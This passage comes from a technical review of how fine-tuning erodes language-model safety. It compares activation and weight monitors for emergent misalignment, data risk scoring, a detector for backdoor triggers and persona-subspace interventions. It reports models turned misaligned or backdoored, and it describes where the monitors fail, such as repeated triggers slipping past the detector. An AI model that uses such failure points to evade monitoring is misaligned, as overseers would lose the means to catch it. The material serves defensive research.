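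Exact null-space projection on a layer's inputs avoids the problem because it keeps the model's outputs on the recorded prompts unchanged, regardless of the curvature. Practical versions are approximate, so they can still fail.

It is still unclear whether real safety directions rotate quickly. SafeAnchor worked better when it updated its directions between subjects, as we would expect if they rotate. But each update adds new directions to the old ones, so the benefit might come from protecting more directions. Springer and colleagues did not test a projection defence.

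*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) gives some evidence that blocking one direction can help for at least 100 steps. The direction is in activation space and points back towards the model's behaviour earlier in training. Blocking movement along it during harmless fine-tuning lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The protection was partial and the method acted on activations, so it is still unclear how well a fixed projection in weight space would work.

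Four of the researchers have since described the theory more cautiously. In an abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) present the three conditions as sufficient for damage and say only that static protection "can fail". The modified example is consistent with both statements, but they still say that the theory proves fourth-power growth, which the example contradicts. The abstract is listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which belongs to a paper on a different subject.

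### Is the Fisher matrix really low-rank?

Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix. They calculated gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every type of matrix, the eigenvalues fell steeply after the first few, as the low-rank condition requires.

But a matrix estimated from 100 gradients has rank 100 at most, so the estimate would have been low-rank even if the true F were not. The steep fall among the first 100 eigenvalues is more informative, but showing that it is specific to safety would have required repeating the measurement with ordinary answers.

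Guo and colleagues made that comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 refusals and 100 correct answers to science questions. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Sensitivity was therefore more concentrated for refusals. This may be partly because refusals tend to use similar phrases, which would give them similar gradients.

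Other results from the same study fit the theory less well. Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. By the quadratic formula, this should have made the model much harder to damage, yet fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still made most of its answers to harmful requests unsafe. After that fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue for refusals in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with only 1.2 times for science answers in a similar test. A single Fisher matrix calculated before training therefore can't describe the whole process. But Guo and colleagues compared only eigenvalues, not eigenvectors, so they did not show that the sensitive subspace rotates.

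These changes may also come partly from how both groups estimated F. The definition averages over answers that the model generates, but both groups used fixed target answers. If a model refuses with probability p, the squared gradient of log p with respect to the refusal score is (1 − p)². When p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, a factor of 2,500, while the true Fisher information, p(1 − p), rises by a factor of only about 25. Guo and colleagues also took their refusals from the data used for the extra safety training, which would have made those answers very likely and their gradients small. So the eigenvalue for refusals might have risen because the model had stopped refusing, and the increase may not explain why it stopped.

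### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues then tested whether finished updates lie in the sensitive directions. For each matrix, they flattened the update ΔW into a single list of numbers, vec(ΔW), and compressed it with the same random projection R that they had used for the gradients. The Overlap Score is

OS = zᵀFz, with z = R vec(ΔW).

Apart from a factor of two, this is the quadratic estimate of damage.

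They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The "selected" Alpaca examples were the 100 whose gradients, computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, most resembled those of harmful data. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's harmfulness ratings, from 1 (safest) to 5, of the models' responses to 520 harmful requests.

| Dataset | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2, full | LLaMA-3.2, LoRA |
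|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Random GSM8K | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

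Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA scores for LLaMA are slightly below the original model's.

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was much higher for the bad advice and openly harmful datasets than for the first three datasets, which the paper classes as benign. The main exception was the selected Alpaca data, which made both models about as harmful as the bad advice did, but whose Overlap Score did not clearly differ from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added too much noise or that Alpaca is too varied. Noise is plausible because compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers each typically changes the cosine between them by about 0.016, which could hide a small overlap.

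The Overlap Score also seems to have missed GSM8K, which raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the level for bad advice, even though the paper groups it with the low-overlap datasets. So the score worked best on obviously bad data and was least reliable when harmless text damaged safety, which is the problem the theory was meant to explain.

The score also grows with the size of the update. Doubling ΔW without changing its direction quadruples the score. A dataset that changes the weights more would therefore get a higher score, and Springer and colleagues don't compare the score with update size alone. They describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed after training, when a developer can use it in place of a test on harmful requests.

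With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. The first is that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, known as intruder dimensions, which make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. The second is that the score misses the effects of curvature, which may be stronger under LoRA.

The Overlap Score experiments did not test the fourth-power law, even where the score worked. They measured each model once, after training, so they don't show whether an update had a sensitive component from the first step or acquired one later through curvature. They also did not estimate γ.

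### A simpler explanation

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that if the first gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace, damage starts immediately and grows as t². They treat this case as less interesting, but it may be more common.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues develop such a theory in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They consider fine-tuning on a few examples with small weight changes and a squared-error loss. In this setting, training moves the weights mainly along combinations of the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. If every such combination also affects the outputs on other inputs, the model can't learn the examples without changing those outputs.

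In a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that raises the output for the input (1, 0.2) by 1. That change is (0.96, 0.19), and it also raises the output for the input (0, 1) by 0.19. This side effect is proportional to the size of the edit and does not require curvature drift. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on such side effects for more general models, though the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, side effects tracked the overlap between gradients, and the distance between inputs predicted them poorly. They tested only linear and simple non-linear models, and their theory predicts that behaviour will change, not that it will become less safe.

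Several measurements on language models also show early effects. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* found that the shift in activations had a cosine of 0.43 with the direction back towards earlier behaviour after one update, and 0.65 by step 20. The value of 0.43 suggests an immediate effect, although curvature could have contributed to the later rise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used the first gradient to predict how far a model's preference for misaligned answers would move on different questions. The predicted part of the movement was about the same size at step 20 as at step 375, so it did not keep accelerating over that period. Neither study measured overlap with the Fisher subspace, so Springer and colleagues' initial condition could still hold there.

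Data chosen to avoid an initial gradient conflict gives mixed evidence for a purely first-order theory. Guo and colleagues tried a second way of selecting Alpaca examples with little conflict. On the Llama model with the most safety training, these examples raised the unsafe rate to 70.6%, compared with 63.4% for random ones. The theory would not predict this if the selection method had measured conflict accurately. But the selected examples could still have had some conflict, and they did less damage than random ones to the other two Llama models.

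Researchers could test this directly by saving a model at several points early in training and measuring the log-probability of refusals at each. If doubling the training time multiplied the damage by about 16, that would support the fourth-power law, while a factor of about 4 would point to an immediate first-order effect. Researchers could also estimate the curvature coupling. Springer and colleagues say that the full matrix H takes too much compute to calculate, but their condition needs only the vector Hg, which researchers can approximate by comparing the gradients before and after one very small training step.

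## Forecasting safety loss from weights and from activations

Safety directions might also predict damage, which would let developers stop a training run or change its data. The most accurate monitor in this section tracks directions in activation space, and it detects emergent misalignment far better than the total size of the weight update. But that comparison left out the direction of the update, which projection methods rely on. Weight directions have done well at other prediction tasks, such as finding the training examples most likely to weaken refusals.

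### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of weight and activation measurements would use both to predict the same outcome in the same training runs. If one method predicts emergent misalignment in one set of models and the other predicts lost refusals in a different set, the results don't show which method is better.

Researchers should also calibrate each predictor on some datasets and test it on others, because it might otherwise only identify the datasets. The test should include harmless training that changes the model a lot, because a predictor that responds to any large change could otherwise be mistaken for one that predicts safety loss. A forecast must also come before the misbehaviour. The Overlap Score does not meet this requirement because it needs a finished update, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* makes its prediction from the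 first gradient. A signal that appears at the same time as the misbehaviour is useful only if measuring it takes fewer resources than testing the model's answers.

The studies below report a missed rate (the share of dangerous cases that the predictor fails to flag) and a false alarm rate (the share of safe cases that it flags). Both depend on the threshold the developers set. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

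Suppose two dangerous models score 9 and 5, and two safe ones score 6 and 2. The dangerous model scores higher in three of the four dangerous-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 5.5, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 50%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches both dangerous models without adding a false alarm, but the AUROC stays the same.

### Monitoring seven traits during training

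In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction d is the difference between the aligned model's average activations under the two sets of prompts, scaled to length one.

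Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at one layer. With h₀ as the average before training and h as the average at the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the shift along a trait is

(h − h₀)·d / ‖h₀‖.

This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. A regression model then converts them into a predicted percentage of misaligned answers.

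The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They calibrated a separate regression for each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, GSM8K and a mostly harmless dataset with some harmful requests. They tested the regressions on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations. Three runs per model and test dataset, with 13 checkpoints each, gave 468 test checkpoints.

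At every checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the model's answers to 72 open questions. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, or at least five answers if all 72 were coherent. By this definition, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

The main monitor used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn non-linear relationships. It missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The table compares it with some of the alternatives tested on the same checkpoints, including ridge regression, a linear method.

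| Measurement | Regression | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil persona" direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
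| Size of the LoRA update, one number | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Size of the LoRA update, per layer | Random forest | 32.7% | 14.3% | 0.898 |
| Size of the LoRA update, per layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |

### Size is a weak rival for direction

The total size of the LoRA update predicted safety loss poorly, about as accurately as the training loss did. This is unsurprising, because weights also change when a model learns something harmless. Recording the size separately for each layer raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.937, so knowing which layers change helps predict safety loss even when the direction of the change is unknown.

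Neither weight measurement captures the direction of an update, however. Two updates that match in size at every layer get the same score, even if one strengthens refusals and the other removes them. The result therefore shows that trait directions in activations predict better than update size, but not that activations predict better than weights in general.

The type of regression also mattered. With ridge regression, the seven trait directions were no better than the per-layer update sizes (AUROC 0.936 versus 0.937) and raised about twice as many false alarms. The trait monitor's large advantage appeared only with non-linear methods. One such method, gradient boosting, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones.

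Monitoring activations worked well only with relevant directions. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with random directions, the random forest missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 32.7% when it used per-layer update sizes. With directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. Choosing relevant directions might also improve forecasts from weights. Researchers could test this by projecting each layer's update onto weight directions for safe and harmful behaviour, then giving the projections to the same random forest.

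### Harmless controls and calibration data

A monitor could have done well on the main test partly by telling number sequences from written advice. The number sequences were the harmless data, and training on them did not make any of the four models dangerous, so those runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 came from early in the dangerous runs.

As a matched control, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. Models trained on the reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on the safe answers. Without recalibration, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

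In Llama, the safe answers shifted the activations along the seven directions 72% as much as the reckless answers did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to more than the amount of change. The same pairs would also be a demanding test for weight measurements, since the two datasets differ only in their answers.

The monitor's accuracy still depends on having dangerous examples in the calibration data. When the researchers left out the bad medical advice dataset and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The main test datasets were quite similar to the bad medical advice dataset, and the misinformation dataset also included medical advice.

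A later analysis removed all the advice datasets from calibration but added the extreme sports data. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68.0% without the sports data. It can therefore detect misalignment from an unfamiliar kind of training data, but only after calibration on enough dangerous models.

### How much warning it gives

The monitor usually raised its alarm when misalignment appeared, not before. Among the 24 dangerous test runs, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint as the misalignment in 16, and late in four. The median lead time was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. For Llama on risky financial advice, the average lead time was 10 steps, or only one checkpoint.

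All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might count them as early warnings. But the monitor gives so little lead time overall that it is mainly useful for detecting safety loss with little compute. It needs one pass through 115 prompts, whereas in the behavioural test the model writes 72 answers and a second model judges each one. A developer could run the monitor often and the behavioural test only after an alarm.

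Behavioural tests might also give some warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above their normal level before scores on tests for broader misbehaviour did. This suggests that narrow misalignment may appear slightly before broad misalignment, so a developer who knows what is wrong with the data could test the model for that fault first.

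### When the monitor needs recalibration

The monitor lost accuracy when the training method changed. Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA-calibrated version to full fine-tuning of the same models, where it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Activations stopped shifting along the main direction after about 10 steps with full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 with LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its threshold was too high. The best threshold would have cut the miss rate to 8.9%, but finding it required knowing which models were dangerous.

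Results on new models were mixed. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but the random forest missed every one in a Qwen model of the same size. Calibrating on the Qwen model's own runs lowered the miss rate to 16.4%.

Longer harmless training also moved the activations a long way. An alarm based only on the main direction of change flagged about 69% of checkpoints during training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, even though the models stayed below the danger threshold. A revised alarm also used the number of training steps as an input and included a long harmless run in its calibration data. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice, and its false alarm rate on Alpaca was 2.8% for Gemma and zero for the other models.

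Models that were already misaligned before training were the hardest case. The original monitor never raised an alarm for them, probably because it measures change from the starting point. When the researchers raised the threshold for danger to 20% misaligned answers, even the recalibrated monitor missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones. A company that downloads a model of unknown history would need to test the model's behaviour before relying on this kind of monitor.

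The study also measured only emergent misalignment, so it does not show how well the monitor would predict a loss of refusals.

### Scoring training examples with weight directions

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which harmless-looking examples would weaken refusals. Their method, SQSD, uses directions in the weights. They trained one copy of an aligned model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe answers, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get a danger direction D and a safety direction S.

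During ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca, the update moved steadily along D and hardly at all along S in all three models tested. Safety declined, but not in proportion to the movement along D. In Qwen3-8B, that movement grew from 0 to about 6 while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. The distance moved along D is therefore an unreliable measure of how much safety a model has lost.

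Some of the movement along D may also be unrelated to danger. The researchers obtained D by training the model to reproduce given answers, as they did with Dolly and Alpaca, but obtained S with a method that compares better and worse answers. Updates from similar training procedures might resemble each other whatever the data contains. A third direction, obtained by training the model to reproduce ordinary harmless answers, would show how much of the movement comes from the procedure.

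To score a training example z, SQSD calculates the small weight update ΔW(z) that one training step on it would produce. For each adapted matrix m, it compares this update with both directions:

risk(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ(z), Dₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ(z), Sₘ)].

If a matrix's update has a cosine of 0.6 with the danger direction and 0.2 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.4 to the risk. Any movement that all examples share because of the training procedure would raise every score by a similar amount and leave the ranking mostly unchanged, so the ranking is better evidence for these directions than the movement during training is.

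Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this should work. Write θ for the model's original weights, θ_D for the weights of the copy trained on unsafe answers and L for the loss on example z. For a small training step with learning rate η,

η[L(z, θ) − L(z, θ_D)] ≈ Δθ(z)·(θ_D − θ).

An example thus pushes the weights towards the harmful copy when the harmful copy assigns a higher probability to the example's answer than the original model does. The same applies to the safe copy.

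However, this derivation uses the full size of each update, while SQSD scales every update to length one because short answers otherwise get higher scores. In a test on Qwen3-8B, leaving out the scaling cut the difference in unsafe answers between the riskiest and safest data from 68.7 to 12.5 percentage points. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the method works so much better with scaling.

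SQSD also requires a careful choice of starting weights. It calculates the updates at weights where a small movement along the direction has a large effect on safety, including a checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run. With less sensitive starting weights, the difference between the riskiest and safest data fell to 37.3 points. A user therefore needs to do some trial training before scoring the data.

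### Weight directions against activations on the same data

For the main test, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by risk and took five groups of 1,000, spaced evenly from the riskiest to the safest. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group and measured the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful questions. If the risk score is good, this percentage should fall steadily and by a large amount from the riskiest group to the safest.

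With a danger direction built from BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had unsafe rates of 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7% after fine-tuning on each of the five Dolly groups. The table shows averages of the published results over three models and two datasets. SQSD appears twice, once for each source of unsafe answers used to build a danger direction.

| Method | What it measures | Difference between riskiest and safest groups (percentage points) | Tests with a steady decline |
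|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails | Weight directions | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, Aegis | Weight directions | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | Safety of the text | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | Activations in safety-sensitive layers | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor, gradient version | Similarity to reference gradients | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Self-Inf-N | Unusual gradients | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor, activation version | Similarity to reference activations | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

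This comparison favours weight directions over activations on the same data and outcome, though not in every case. LARF separated the extremes better than SQSD for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with unsafe rates of 84.2% and 1.1%, but it failed completely on Llama 2. None of the activation methods resembled the seven-trait monitor, so a stronger activation method might do as well as the weight directions.

The reward model rates how safe an example's text is without using the weights or activations of the model that will be trained. Surprisingly, it nearly matched SQSD with the Aegis direction at separating the extremes. SQSD had a clearer advantage in ranking the examples in between.

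SQSD scores also transferred between models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B produced a steady decline when used to choose data for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For Llama, however, even the group ranked safest gave an unsafe rate of 28.0%, compared with 4.7% when the scores came from Llama's own weights. The risk seems to depend on both the text and the model.

Unlike the trait monitor, SQSD can be used before the main training run. It ranks the examples in a dataset by risk but doesn't predict how unsafe a model will become. A developer could use it to leave out risky examples but would still need to test the resulting model.

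### Using weight directions to catch hidden triggers

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) combines weights and activations to monitor a model after fine-tuning. Its method, WeightWatch, flags prompts that activate unusual behaviour, such as those containing a hidden trigger that switches off refusals. It doesn't predict whether training will damage a model.

WeightWatch takes the singular value decomposition of the weight updates to two matrices in each layer, the attention output and the second stage of the feed-forward block. It keeps the top 20 output directions of each, or 40 per layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags any prompt or answer that produces a cosine outside this range, then widens the range to include the new value.

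Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a limit on false alarms. If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which shrinks as n grows.

The WeightWatch tests covered nine kinds of backdoored model, trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In eight, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of answers to triggered prompts, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in ordinary conversations. These figures cover the first time a trigger appears. The range of values counted as normal widens after each alarm, so a repeat of the same attack might go undetected.

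In a comparison on five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch, which uses directions from the weights, detected 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only the size of the activation difference between the two models being compared detected more than 96% in two of the five, but only 11.5%, 19.8% and 51.8% in the others. Nghiem and colleagues found that activation directions beat the size of weight changes. Directions beat size in both studies, so the results are little evidence of whether weights or activations are the better source of directions.

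Weights do have one practical advantage for this task, because the weight update contains traces of the trigger even if the defender has never seen it. Finding a trigger direction from activations requires examples of the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. In one model, the main directions of variation in the activations separated triggered prompts when 313 were available, but not when there were only 10. Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts didn't help much, because a harmful prompt need not contain the trigger.

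The method was less reliable for unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget a topic. It flagged 91.0% and 95.4% of answers about the forgotten topics in two models, but only 36.2% in a third.

### Geometry and repair in public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Their main aim was to repair such models without further training. They compute a difference-of-means direction v, scaled to length one, from harmful and harmless prompts in the original aligned model. The repair then adds

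ΔW = λvvᵀW

to the matrices that write to the residual stream. This is the reverse of deleting a refusal direction: with λ = 0.2, each matrix writes 20% more strongly along v. The main version uses a separate direction for each layer, and one adapter can serve every fine-tuned model with the same aligned starting point.

For eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the aligned model's 55.8. The score for answering harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9. In the same test, RESTA raised the safety score less, to 56.7, but slightly improved the handling of harmless requests.

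The researchers then asked whether two simple measurements could predict where the adapter would help. They tested 20 models from four families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters and including one base model. One measurement was the cosine between a model's refusal direction and that of its aligned counterpart. The other was the relative size of the weight change in one matrix. They measured the benefit as the change in the average of four scores: safety, resistance to cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability.

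Neither measurement predicted the adapter's benefit. Among the 12 smaller models, the rank correlation with the benefit was −0.40 for the cosine and −0.05 for the size of the weight change. The base Llama model and a coding model had almost identical measurements, with cosines of 0.40 and 0.41 and weight changes of 18.3%, but the adapter raised the base model's average score by 6.1 points and lowered the coding model's by 2.0.

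The cosine also predicted the original damage poorly, with a correlation of −0.23. But this damage score again includes general ability, so it is a weak measure of safety loss. With the published safety scores alone, the correlations for the 12 models are stronger, at about −0.49 for the cosine and 0.59 for the size of the weight change.

Three models account for most of that relationship. Each differs from the aligned Llama model by 18.3%, and one of them is the base model. The other two were therefore probably trained from the base model and never received the aligned model's safety training. Without these three, the correlations are 0.08 and 0.23. Both measurements could identify models that had probably never received the original safety training, but they were only weakly related to damage from fine-tuning itself.

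Han and Takahashi also checked whether weight changes pointed along the original refusal direction. In the smaller models, the alignment was close to 0.022, the value expected for a random direction in a layer with 2,048 outputs. Squaring it gives an energy ratio of about 0.05%. But the refusal direction had turned substantially in several of these models, possibly because of changes in earlier layers. The projection of a layer's update onto the old refusal direction may therefore look unremarkable even when the refusal direction has changed.

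These negative results have limits. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, but all three agreed only 22% of the time, and such noisy scores would weaken any correlation. For several of the tested models, choosing a different layer or different token positions also changed the cosine by about 0.5, so a better-chosen measurement might predict safety loss more accurately.

### Predictors compared

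The accuracy figures below aren't directly comparable except where the outcome is the same.

| Predictor | Access needed | Outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions in activations (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations at each checkpoint and earlier runs with known results | Emergent misalignment at that checkpoint | 1.8% missed, 2.0% false alarms, AUROC 0.989 |
| Size of the LoRA update, one number | Weights at each checkpoint and earlier runs with known results | Emergent misalignment at that checkpoint | 50.2% missed, 16.7% false alarms, AUROC 0.760 |
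| Size of the LoRA update, per layer | Weights at each checkpoint and earlier runs with known results | Emergent misalignment at that checkpoint | 17.1% missed, 10.8% false alarms, AUROC 0.937 |
| Danger and safety directions in weights (Wang and colleagues) | Gradients for each example, a harmful copy, a safe copy and a trial run | Which training examples weaken refusals most | Steady decline from riskiest to safest data in 10 of 12 tests |
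| Top directions of the weight update (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and activations during use | Whether a prompt contains a hidden trigger | 93–100% detected in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the other, with false alarms below 1% |
| Cosine between refusal directions (Han and Takahashi) | Activations of the aligned and fine-tuned models | Benefit from a safety adapter | Rank correlation of −0.40 in 12 models |
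| Size of the weight change in one matrix | Weights of the aligned and fine-tuned models | Benefit from a safety adapter | Rank correlation of −0.05 in 12 models |

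## Intervening in weights and in activations on the same model

The forecasting studies used different models, data and outcomes, so they can't show whether weights or activations are better for finding safety directions. A more direct test blocks the same directions in the activations during training and, separately, in the weight updates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, reports such a test for emergent misalignment. Only the activation intervention worked, whereas in a study of refusals, a weight constraint protected models better than an activation constraint. The results seem to depend more on how much each constraint leaves the model free to change than on whether it applies to weights or activations.

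### A persona subspace found before training

Nadaf began with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious, helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the two descriptions of the writer.

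Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and took the four strongest directions of difference in each subject as that subject's persona subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the persona subspaces of two subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Writing style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.80, so sharing directions across subjects is not unique to personas. But only 18% of the combined persona subspace lay inside the combined style subspace, so the two are mostly distinct.

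The interventions use a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. Nadaf fixed these directions before fine-tuning any model, so the results could not have influenced the choice. The experiment does not show whether the subspace came from pre-training or from safety training, because the model had already been through both.

### The same subspace blocked in two places

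For the activation experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice. On every training pass, each activation h at the three layers became

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are that layer's persona directions. The gradients flowing back through these layers lost the same component. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results depend only on what the weights had learned.

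The weight experiment filtered the output side of the LoRA update BA. At each step, Nadaf replaced the gradient of B with

(I − UUᵀ)∇B,

where U combines the persona directions of all three layers, 12 at most. Another version did the reverse and kept only UUᵀ∇B.

A larger Qwen model judged the answers. The last column shows how often the fine-tuned model still gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on.

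| Matrices trained | Intervention | Misaligned answers | Bad advice on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types | None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Seven types | Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven types | Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Two types | None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Two types | Persona subspace removed from gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
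| Two types | Only the persona subspace kept in gradients | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The activation result was robust within this model. After two epochs of training, the misalignment rate was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. When the training data was reckless sports advice, the rates were 0.0% and 25.9%. The persona directions overlap considerably with the direction for the model's normal assistant character, but the rate was still 0.0% when that overlap was removed first.

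Adding the strongest persona direction to the original model also caused misalignment without fine-tuning. The misalignment rate rose from 0% at the smallest dose to 45.4% at the largest dose that kept answers coherent, while a random direction of the same size had no effect in that range. In a model that was already misaligned, removing the subspace at inference lowered the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace therefore matters more while misalignment is forming than afterwards, when the model may also express it in other ways.

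In the last row of the table, a weight update confined to the persona directions, at most 12 of 5,120 output directions, still produced 11.5% misaligned answers. Writing along these directions can therefore cause some misalignment, but training can also cause misalignment without doing so. Nadaf did not test an update confined to 12 random directions, which might have done the same.

### Limits of the comparison

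The activation experiment trained adapters on seven types of matrix, while the weight experiment trained them only on the two that write to the residual stream. Without any intervention, both set-ups produced similar rates of misalignment, so this difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A strict comparison would still train the same matrices in both.

The random control for the activation experiment is also weak. Four random directions hold about 0.08% of an activation's energy on average, while the persona subspace holds much more. Removing any directions that the model uses heavily might have disrupted training in the same way. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run a control that removed other directions the model uses as heavily.

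Before the experiment, Nadaf decided that a successful intervention should keep performance on the training task within five points. Performance fell from 90.2% to zero. Some loss was unavoidable, because the task was to give bad advice and the same alignment score determined both task performance and misalignment. A model fine-tuned on harmless data scored 100% under the projection, but the scoring would have counted any well-aligned answer as a success. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can learn a useful skill with the subspace removed, or whether it can still portray a bad character when asked.

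The model may also have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is missing. The projection was always on during training and off during testing. Testing the model with the projection on would show whether training failed to teach the behaviour or tied it to the missing subspace.

All these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a persona direction from activations during training at two other model sizes, and misalignment fell at both.

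### Why the two interventions can disagree

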